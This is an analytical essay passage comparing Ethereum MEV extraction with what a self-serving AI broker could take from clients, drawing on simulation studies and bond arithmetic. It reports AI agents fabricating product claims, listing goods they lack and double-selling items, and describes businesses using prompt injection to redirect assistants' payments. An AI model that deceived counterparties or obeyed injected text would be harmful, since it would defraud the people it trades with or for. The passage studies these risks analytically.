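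Some of that profit requires no privileged information. A reseller who knew the range of limits, but not which client had which, would have to charge everyone the same price. Its best price would be $140 or $150. At $150, five clients would buy, earning the reseller $60 each, or $300 in total. Knowing the individual limits is therefore worth another $250. But if the clients buy only through the agent, no reseller can reach them, and the whole $550 is position value.

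The sums change if all ten clients can also buy the chair from a shop for $120.

| | No shop | Shop sells the chair for $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of an agent that knows every limit | $550 | $270 |
| Profit of a reseller charging one price | $300 | $240 |
| Position value | $250 | $30 |

Control over the order adds to a dishonest agent's potential profit if the supplier has only five chairs. The agent could sell them to the clients with the five highest limits, for a profit of $400, and tell the others that the chairs had sold out. No client pays more than its limit in any of these cases, so every completed purchase looks successful.

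An operator can also favour a supplier without reselling anything. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, using nine models. The buyer had private information about demand, and delay reduced the value of a deal. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds on average, when 1.25 would have been ideal. How the two sides divided the gains depended mainly on how patient the agents were instructed to be, which accounted for 90% of the explained variation. An operator that had a private arrangement with a supplier could set its agent's patience to suit that supplier, without the agent having to tell a client anything false.

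### The offer that arrives first

Microsoft researchers tested how much the order of offers matters when AI agents do the buying. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents represent restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the items' average price to the customer, and any other purchase is worth nothing. The assistants were instructed to meet all the requirements at the lowest price.

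The assistants accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and usually ignored the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the smallest gap in their results is 4.5-fold. In that case, GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. The order of search results mattered much less. When the search returned three identical businesses, the leading models chose each of them about equally often.

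These percentages give a rough value for a place in the queue. Suppose a contractor makes $20 on each order. With GPT-4.1 as the buyer, moving from third place to first raises the chance of a sale by 46.7 percentage points, which is worth $9.34. If the buyer always takes the first offer, first place is worth the full $20. As in a stock-exchange race, the contractor benefits from arriving first, however small the lead. A marketplace operator that delivers the messages could sell first place or briefly delay a competitor's offer.

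Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses in the simulated marketplace to mistakes by the assistants, not to anybody's conflict of interest. The experiment therefore shows that order can be valuable in a market of AI agents, but not that an intermediary collected the value. That value depends on a weakness that developers could correct, for example by making an assistant wait for several offers before choosing. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

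When the number of search results shown to the assistants rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. An intermediary that shortens the list can therefore help customers, but it also decides which businesses they never hear about.

### Skill that clients did not notice

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods on behalf of people. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told its AI model, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend and traded in the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. In the version of the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

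Anthropic ran four versions at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus received $2.68 more on average, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic cautions that the averages may overstate the effect on prices, because Opus may also have found better opportunities.

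Opus's advantage came from skill rather than position, and anyone could have had it by using the better model. The software gave the agents turns at random and each agent had one client, so no agent could delay other people's offers or compare several clients' limits.

Participants did not notice the difference, which is the more worrying result for a broker's clients. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had obtained for them. Clients who can't tell how well an agent negotiates will probably also fail to notice when their strong negotiator is working for somebody else.

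Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices in Project Deal, while patience had a large effect in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. That study made delay costly and varied patience deliberately, so its 90% figure may not apply to ordinary haggling.

### Agents that sell what they do not have

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for misconduct by agents acting for users. They simulated three second-hand marketplaces, each with 100 agents trading for 30 days. They then copied each market in its final state, put a model under test in charge of 20 of the agents, and ran the copy for another week. They tested five models in every market under three sets of instructions, for 45 runs in total. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only goods they owned and describe them truthfully. A second set added sales targets and deadlines. The third, adversarial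 set told agents to get money out of other traders, for example by listing goods they did not have.

| | Ordinary instructions | Adversarial instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' deals completed with an unavailable item or an overstated condition | 15.4% | 33.4% |
| The same, for GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| The same, for GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| Deals the platform recorded as completed | 86% | 83% |
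| Weekly earnings per agent | $20 | $33 |
| Weekly earnings after an inspection audit | $17.65 | $18.18 |

All five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, even under ordinary instructions. Targets and deadlines raised the number of these attempts from 71 to 107, although the instructions did not ask the agents to break any rules.

The audit in the last row assumes that a buyer who inspected an item before confirming the purchase would have spotted any problem and refused the item. On that assumption, the adversarial instructions added only 53 cents a week to an agent's earnings, instead of $13. Inspection works here because a buyer can see that a phone is scratched or missing, whereas a client can't inspect the order in which a broker handled requests.

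Each agent in BazaarBench acted for one user and cheated strangers, so the results measure dishonest trading rather than what an intermediary could take from its own clients.

Penalties for dishonesty may also affect AI agents differently from people. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had competing agents write product listings. The agents knew some of each product's true features and could add more claims. Even when the agents were told to be honest, fabrication rates ranged from 63% to 80% across the models.

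The marketplace in this study can't check the claims. It sees only customers' complaints, some of them mistaken, and lowers a seller's reputation by

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity of the penalty. Complaint rates up to τ, about 7.5%, carry no penalty, which protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. With λ at about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for a seller with none, because buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully and so complain about fewer of its lies.

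The penalty reduced dishonest sellers' sales without hurting honest sellers, but on its own it hardly changed what the agents wrote. They became more honest only when the software also responded to a fall in reputation by adding an instruction to reconsider what might have caused it. When that instruction stayed in the agent's memory, fabrication fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model.

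This is a problem for the bond inequality, which assumes that whoever decides whether to cheat weighs the penalty against the gain. An operator can weigh them, but the model making the decisions may not, even when the penalty is already hurting its sales. A bond would then work only if it led the operator to change the model, its instructions or the surrounding software. The study tested sellers' agents that used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models, or agents that act as intermediaries, may respond differently.

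### A mediator that could not cheat

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested eight arrangements for trade among self-interested agents. Eighteen agents bartered three kinds of goods for 200 rounds, and an agent could take its partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. The most resilient arrangement let agents hand a trade to a mediator, which could carry it out as proposed, split the difference or cancel it. The most effective attack on this arrangement reduced honest agents' benefit by 13.3% but did not stop the trading.

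The mediator was part of the simulation's software and followed a design the agents had voted for. It had no account in which to collect profits, so the experiment shows how much a neutral mediator is worth to a market but doesn't show how much a dishonest one could take.

None of these experiments measures extraction by an AI intermediary, but BazaarBench's method of copying a market could be adapted to do so. In one copy, an agent would see several clients' price limits and control the order of their offers. In the other, it would have only an ordinary trader's view. If the agent were told to earn as much as possible in both, the difference in its earnings would be a rough estimate of what the position is worth. The estimate could be too low if a more skilful agent could make better use of the position.

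### How far the parallel with MEV holds

Like an Ethereum block builder, an AI broker sees requests that outsiders can't see, chooses the order in which it handles them, and can act on them faster than its clients could check. The ten price limits are like private orders sent to a single builder, because nobody else can compete for the profit.

Measuring that profit would be much harder than on Ethereum. Researchers can find sandwich attacks because Ethereum publishes every completed trade in order, whereas a broker's records belong to its operator. Even someone who could read them might not see the harm. In BazaarBench, the share of deals recorded as completed barely changed when the rate of misconduct more than doubled. Poor records also lower the chance of detection, q, so a bond would have to be larger to deter the same gain.

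Slower settlement gives clients some protection. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, contrasts ordinary web services, where mistakes usually do little harm and can be reversed, with blockchain transactions, which are final. A client who paid $190 for a chair and learns that it cost the agent $90 may be able to return it or dispute the payment. A late job is harder to put right because the client can't recover the lost time.

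That protection weakens when agents pay each other on a blockchain. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*, a survey by Mao, Wang and colleagues, describes several such payment systems, some in use and others only proposed. In one, the buyer's money stays in escrow until a separate evaluator agent decides whether the work meets the agreed terms. This prevents the seller from taking the money and delivering nothing, but it gives whoever controls the evaluator power over the payment. The survey cites an unaudited figure of more than $3 million that agents have paid each other without escrow or verification.

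Clients can also ask a broker to promise in a contract that it will act only for them. The judge who acquitted the Peraire-Bueno brothers stressed that Ethereum had no terms of use, but a purchasing service can have them. A contract lets clients sue if they discover a breach, though it is of little use against an anonymous operator or one with no money.

Dissatisfied clients can leave a broker, whereas Ethereum users can't choose who proposes the next block. In the chair example, the shop selling the chair for $120 cut the value of the agent's position from $250 to $30. A broker with a good reputation could also lose future fees by treating clients badly. Both protections require clients to compare results, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Participants in Project Deal did not notice price differences of about a fifth of the median price, and most stockbrokers hardly changed where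 they sent orders even when some wholesalers were persistently more expensive.

### Who would get the money

The profit from a sandwich attack goes to an address that somebody controls, while the profit from a dishonest AI broker could go to several parties. The operator would receive it if the agent resold goods at clients' limit prices. A supplier might gain by paying the operator for better treatment. The model would usually gain nothing, unless it controlled a wallet or account that nobody supervised.

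An outsider who hijacked the agent could also take the money. In *Magentic Marketplace*, some businesses used prompt injection, putting text in their descriptions that looked like instructions to the customer's assistant. This often redirected all payments to those businesses when the assistant ran on GPT-4o or one of two smaller open models, but it had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A malicious API router could do the same by altering the instructions an agent receives.

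The most suitable safeguard depends on who would gain from misusing the agent's position. A bond posted by the operator may deter the operator, but not a hijacker, who has no money at stake. The bond might still encourage the operator to improve security if its terms made the operator pay for thefts by outsiders.

A more basic objection is that the parallel with MEV assumes someone seeking profit, which an AI agent need not do. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) lends this some support. It simulated markets in which sellers know better than their customers what the customers need, as car mechanics often do. Human sellers in comparable experiments cheat some of the time, but the AI sellers cheated almost always or almost never, depending on the objective they were given. In BazaarBench, GPT-5.5 completed only slightly more dishonest sales when it was instructed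 to exploit other traders. A broker that used a well-behaved model with suitable instructions might never abuse its position.

But the objection is about how likely an agent is to defect, whereas position value measures how much a defection would yield. The ten price limits are worth the same to whoever controls the agent, whatever the model's motives. The experiment with AI sellers also supports this reply, since changing their objective was enough to make honest sellers dishonest. An operator could make that change in a few minutes, without persuading a reluctant employee.

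The model's behaviour can still affect how much a particular attacker gets. An operator whose model refused to cheat could replace it with another model or with ordinary software, since reselling ten chairs at ten known prices takes no intelligence. But a hijacker who can only send messages to the agent needs the model to cooperate, so a model that reliably resists manipulation reduces both the amount that hijacker could take and the chance of a theft.

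## What the cases share, and how far past profits bound future ones

Nobody has measured what an AI broker could take from its clients, so any estimate has to draw on positions with a longer record. The nine cases compare as follows.

| Case | What the intermediary sees | What it controls | Measured value | Who kept it | Penalty for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock exchange specialists | Waiting orders on both sides | When an order trades, and with whom | SEC: $154.1 million at five firms, 1999–2003 | The firms, which paid specialists a share | Repayment plus $87.7 million; no criminal case survived |
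| Ethereum's public queue | Pending orders, like everyone else | Miners set the order and could sell places | Qin and colleagues: $540.54 million, December 2018 to August 2021 | Searchers at first, mostly miners once bids were sealed | None |
| Ethereum proposers | Only the bids, until they sign | Which block to publish | Wahrstätter and colleagues: about 160,000 ETH, September 2022 to 1 May 2023 | Proposers | About 1 ETH for signing two blocks; none for the order inside a block |
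| Ethereum builders | Private orders and bundles | The contents and order of a block | Rosenmayr and Samadi: $404 million, January 2024 to August 2026 | Builders, before refunds | Loss of customers |
| CEX-DEX searchers | Prices on both markets | A place in the block, which they buy | Wu and colleagues: $233.8 million, August 2023 to March 2025 | Builders about 60%, searchers about 40% | None |
| Fast traders | The same news as their rivals | A lead of microseconds, or 200 milliseconds on Arbitrum | Aquilina and colleagues: about £60 million a year in the UK, from 2015 data | The fastest firms, before the cost of speed | None |
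| The April 2023 validator | Bots' signed trades, through a relay's flaw | The contents of one block | $25 million in one block | The two brothers who ran it | About 1 ETH; acquittal on the fraud charges |
| LLM API routers | Prompts, tool calls and exposed keys | What passes between agent and model | None | Unknown | Usually only lost customers |
| AI schedulers and brokers | Clients' deadlines, plans and price limits | Which client comes first, and on what terms | None | Operator, supplier or hijacker, depending on the abuse | Whatever a contract provides |

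Adding up the amounts would count some money twice, since part of what builders kept came from CEX-DEX searchers.

In most of the measured cases, the seller of access got the larger share if several buyers could use that access, and the holder kept the money if nobody else could see the opportunity. Arbitrum's fast lane is an exception, because two firms won most of the auctions and probably earned more than they paid. The April 2023 validator is another, because it created its own opportunity. Where researchers tested forecasts, the general level of profit was easier to predict than a single large gain. Except in the specialists' case, penalties were either absent or small compared with the largest gains.

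### Observed profit is a floor

An observed profit is easy to defend as an estimate because somebody made it. Whoever controlled the order of transactions at that moment could have made at least as much, and often more. *Clockwork Finance* re-examined one of the largest recorded arbitrages between two on-chain exchanges. The trader made 76 ETH, but the best sequence of trades would have yielded 123 ETH, so 38% of the value went uncollected.

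Babel, Javaheripi and colleagues (2023) found a similar result with Lanturn, a program that uses machine learning to search for profitable sequences of transactions and tests them against the real contract code. On historical data from three exchanges and a lending program, it consistently found more value than bots had taken, partly through strategies that nobody had documented. A trader might not have found the same sequences in the few seconds available, but a patient intermediary can prepare its search in advance.

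However, a privileged position can be worth less than the observed profit. Anyone could have attempted the 76 ETH arbitrage, so although the holder of such a position could have taken more than that, the figure may overstate what the position would have added.

### An auction price depends on trust

Auction prices come closer to the value of the position, since bidders won't pay for what they could get without it. But the winner usually pays only slightly more than the runner-up would have, and bidders who have to commit early base their bids on an average block or minute rather than the best one.

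The price also depends on whether bidders expect the seller to cheat. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) models a builder that receives searchers' sealed bids and can read the trades that come with them. Sometimes the builder copies the winning trade for itself instead of honouring the auction. The searcher's transaction then fails, and the searcher pays nothing.

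Suppose an arbitrage is worth 1 ETH, the builder could capture 90% of that by copying it, and normal competition leads the searcher to bid 0.6 ETH. The searcher has two sensible choices:

- Bid 0.6 ETH and keep 0.4 ETH, unless the builder cheats.
- Bid 0.9 ETH and keep 0.1 ETH for certain, because copying the trade would earn the builder no more than the bid.

If v is the value of the trade, b the normal bid and γ the share the builder can copy, the searcher switches to the safe bid once the builder cheats on more than

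(γv − b) ÷ (v − b)

of opportunities. Here that is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75%. The same arbitrage therefore sells for 0.6 ETH to a searcher who trusts the builder and for 0.9 ETH to one who expects to be robbed. A trusted builder that cheats gains an extra 0.3 ETH, while a notorious one gains nothing extra. Prices from a long period of honest dealing thus leave out exactly the amount that a trusted intermediary could gain by breaking its word.

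Adadurov and colleagues then estimate this gap in a dataset of extraction on Ethereum. Bids for sandwich attacks were close to the full value, which left little for a cheating builder to take. Arbitrage and liquidations left considerably more. The estimates of γ are uncertain because they come from the point where the highest bids, as a share of value, level off, and ordinary competition could also produce such a plateau.

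The model also assumes that a cheating builder can take no more than the value of the trade it copies. The validator in April 2023 took the bots' capital instead, so sandwich bots lost large sums in the kind of trade where this method finds the smallest gap.

### Computing the most that anyone could take

A third approach works from the contracts' rules instead of past behaviour. The tool in *Clockwork Finance* does this in four steps:

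1. The user supplies simplified models of the contracts, written in a language that a theorem prover can handle.
2. The user specifies a starting state, the pending transactions, and templates for transactions the block's producer might add. The templates can leave the amounts open.
3. The user states a claim, for example that the producer can extract nothing.
4. The prover either proves the claim or returns a sequence of transactions that violates it, with a formula for the profit.

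The models leave out some of the conditions that would make a real transaction fail. The prover may therefore find attacks that would not work in practice, but these omissions don't cause it to miss attacks that would work. A second program removes the false alarms by running each attack on a copy of the ledger, which takes 39 milliseconds on average.

A proof of this kind covers only the contracts, transactions and templates in the model. It does not rule out an attacker who writes a new contract or sends a transaction that no template describes. It also covers only one state at a time, so it leaves out what a producer could gain by waiting.

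Computing power also limits the search. Nine transactions have 362,880 possible orderings, and ten have more than 3.6 million. The tool searched every ordering only for blocks with nine or fewer relevant transactions. For larger blocks it tried 400,000 random orderings, so the highest value it found is another floor and may be below the true maximum. In the smaller blocks, trying a random 1% of the orderings usually found about 70% of the value.

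A new contract can make even a correct bound obsolete. Suppose an exchange pool holds 1,000 tokens and 900 ETH, and pending orders would buy tokens for 60 ETH and sell a similar amount back. Somebody then launches a betting contract that lets a player stake 100 ETH and get back 200 ETH if the pool ever holds more ETH than tokens.

If the purchases and sales alternate, the pool may never reach that point. But a block producer can place a bet and put all the purchases first, which leaves the pool with 960 ETH and 937.5 tokens. The producer collects the 100 ETH prize and then lets the sales go through. The exchange's code and its customers' orders have not changed, but the producer can extract 100 ETH more.

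*Clockwork Finance* used historical data to test a more realistic combination, in which MakerDAO, a large lending program, took its prices from Uniswap. MakerDAO did not do this, but if it had, a producer could have extracted a total of $542,827 in the 20 blocks with the largest liquidations.

### Machine-checked bounds

*Certifying optimal MEV strategies with Lean* (Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, 2025) aims for exact values instead of lower or upper bounds, using Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The method starts with a guess at the most an attacker could extract from each possible state. The proof must then show that some sequence of moves achieves the guess for the starting state, and that no move earns more than the drop in the guess from one state to the next. If both hold, no sequence of moves, however long, can earn more than the guess for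 the starting state.

One of their examples shows how this works. An exchange pool without fees holds six units each of two tokens, A and B, which are worth $4 and $9 elsewhere (the original gives the prices without a currency). A user has sent an order to swap three A for at least one B. The attacker can sandwich the order like this:

| Move | Pool afterwards | Attacker's gain | Most still extractable |
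|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 A, 6 B | – | $9 |
| Attacker swaps 3 A for 2 B | 9 A, 4 B | $6 | $3 |
| User swaps 3 A for 1 B | 12 A, 3 B | $0 | $3 |
| Attacker swaps 1 B for 3 A | 9 A, 4 B | $3 | $0 |

Every gain matches the fall in the last column, so the sandwich earns the full $9. The hard part is proving that no other move could beat the guess in any state the attacker might reach. For an exchange with one pending order, this proof took about 3,200 lines of Lean, plus about 1,200 for the exchange and the case without an order. Bartoletti and colleagues say that repeating the strategy handles several swap orders, but the main proof covers only one.

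This exactness applies to a simplified exchange without trading fees, deposits or withdrawals. The model also allows fractions of any size, whereas Ethereum programs calculate in whole units.

Rounding rarely matters much, but Bartoletti and colleagues constructed a case in which it determines whether an attacker can profit. A game deducts a 0.1% fee from each deposit and pays its whole balance to the player whose deposit brings the balance to 9,991 tokens. A user is about to deposit 10,001 tokens. With exact arithmetic, the fee is 10.001 tokens, so the balance reaches only 9,990.999. An attacker can then deposit slightly more than one token and win nearly 9,991. If the game uses whole tokens, the fee rounds down to 10, so the user wins and the attacker gets nothing.

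A proof also doesn't cover moves that the model's designer forgot. Bartoletti and colleagues warn that omitting even one could hide an attack. A proof about the exchange alone would not have covered the April 2023 theft, because the attackers gained their advantage from a flaw in a relay.

### A bond of ten times the average

All three methods can therefore miss the largest gain, which is what a bond has to cover. Suppose that the most an intermediary could take in any one hour is $10 with a probability of 99%, $1,000 with a probability of 0.99%, and $1,000,000 with a probability of 0.01%. The mean is

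0.99 × 10 + 0.0099 × 1,000 + 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 9.90 + 9.90 + 100 = $119.80.

A cautious client might ask for a bond of ten times the mean, or $1,198. If we assume for simplicity that cheating is always detected, always costs the intermediary the whole bond and doesn't affect its future income, the bond deters cheating in all but one hour in 10,000. An intermediary that works around the clock would face such an hour about once every 14 months, and would then gain 835 times the bond by cheating.

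In practice, the client doesn't know the probabilities and has to estimate the mean from a record. The next table shows the probability that a record doesn't include the million-dollar hour, and the average the client would typically see.

| Length of record | Chance of no million-dollar hour | Average without one | Average with exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (720 hours) | 93% | $20 | $1,409 |
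| One year | 42% | $20 | $134 |
| Three years | 7% | $20 | $58 |

After a typical month, ten times the average is about $200, which doesn't cover the $1,000 hours that come about every four days. If the month includes the million-dollar hour, the client would require a bond of about $14,000, which is still too small by a factor of 71 to cover an hour like that.

The highest profit on record is a better guide than the average to how large future profits can be, but only if the record includes the rare, highly profitable hour. Even then, it bounds future profits in this example only because the example caps them at $1 million. Nobody has established how large Ethereum's block payments can get.

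A clean record does limit how often such hours can plausibly occur. If something hasn't happened in n independent trials, a common rule of thumb puts its highest plausible probability at 3/n, with 95% confidence. After a year without a million-dollar hour, up to about three a year would still be plausible. The rule doesn't limit their size. Real opportunities also cluster, so a quiet year is weaker evidence than 8,760 independent hours would be. Stichler found signs that even the ranking of Ethereum's block payments is harder to predict for the more valuable half than for the rest.

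A patient intermediary behaves honestly until a million-dollar hour arrives, then takes the money and keeps $998,802 after losing its bond. It gives up little by waiting, because these rare hours account for 83% of everything it could take. By then it has served honestly for 10,000 hours on average, so its clients have good reason to trust it.

### Can honest intermediaries afford a larger bond?

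A bond of $1,000,000 would remove the temptation to steal if every theft were detected. If only half were, the bond would have to be $2,000,000. But at an illustrative cost of 5% a year, tying up even $1,000,000 costs $50,000 a year, which an honest intermediary earning $2 an hour in fees, or $17,520 a year, could not afford. It could easily pay the $60 a year that a $1,198 bond would cost.

Even ten years of future fees, $175,200 in total, wouldn't close the gap. The business would go to firms with plenty of capital, leaving clients fewer intermediaries to choose from.

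On Ethereum the requirement would be impossible to meet. If each of a million validators had to deposit the 13,900 ETH or so that the brothers took in April 2023, together they would need more than a hundred times all the ETH in existence.

A bond that varied with the value of the work being handled would be cheaper. At the same 5%, borrowing $1,000,000 for an hour costs $5.71. But somebody has to recognise the valuable hour before the intermediary can act on it, and the intermediary often knows first because only it sees all the clients' orders together.

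A more promising reply to the objection is to narrow the position. Suppose a second party has to approve anything that would let the intermediary take more than $1,000 in an hour. The bond then only has to be $1,000, which costs $50 a year, and the mean amount the intermediary could take falls from $119.80 to $19.90. An honest intermediary loses no fees as long as the approvals don't drive away its large clients.

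Slippage limits, sealed routers and the narrow privilege sold in Arbitrum's fast lane already work this way. Adadurov and colleagues similarly conclude that a better format for block auctions is not enough if the builder can still exploit the bids and trades it has seen.

Narrowing a privileged position also has drawbacks. Approvals take time, and the approver gains some power. Dividing a large job among several intermediaries helps only if they don't collude. Limits can also fail, as the relay's did in April 2023, so a small bond is safe only if the limit holds.

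Still, a narrower position makes the largest possible gain smaller and easier to calculate. In the pool with six units of each token, if the user sets no minimum, an attacker with unlimited money can get as close to $18 as they like without reaching it. A minimum of one B cuts the largest gain to $9. A minimum of two B, which the pool was offering when the user sent the order, leaves only the $6 from ordinary arbitrage, which the attacker could make without the user's order.
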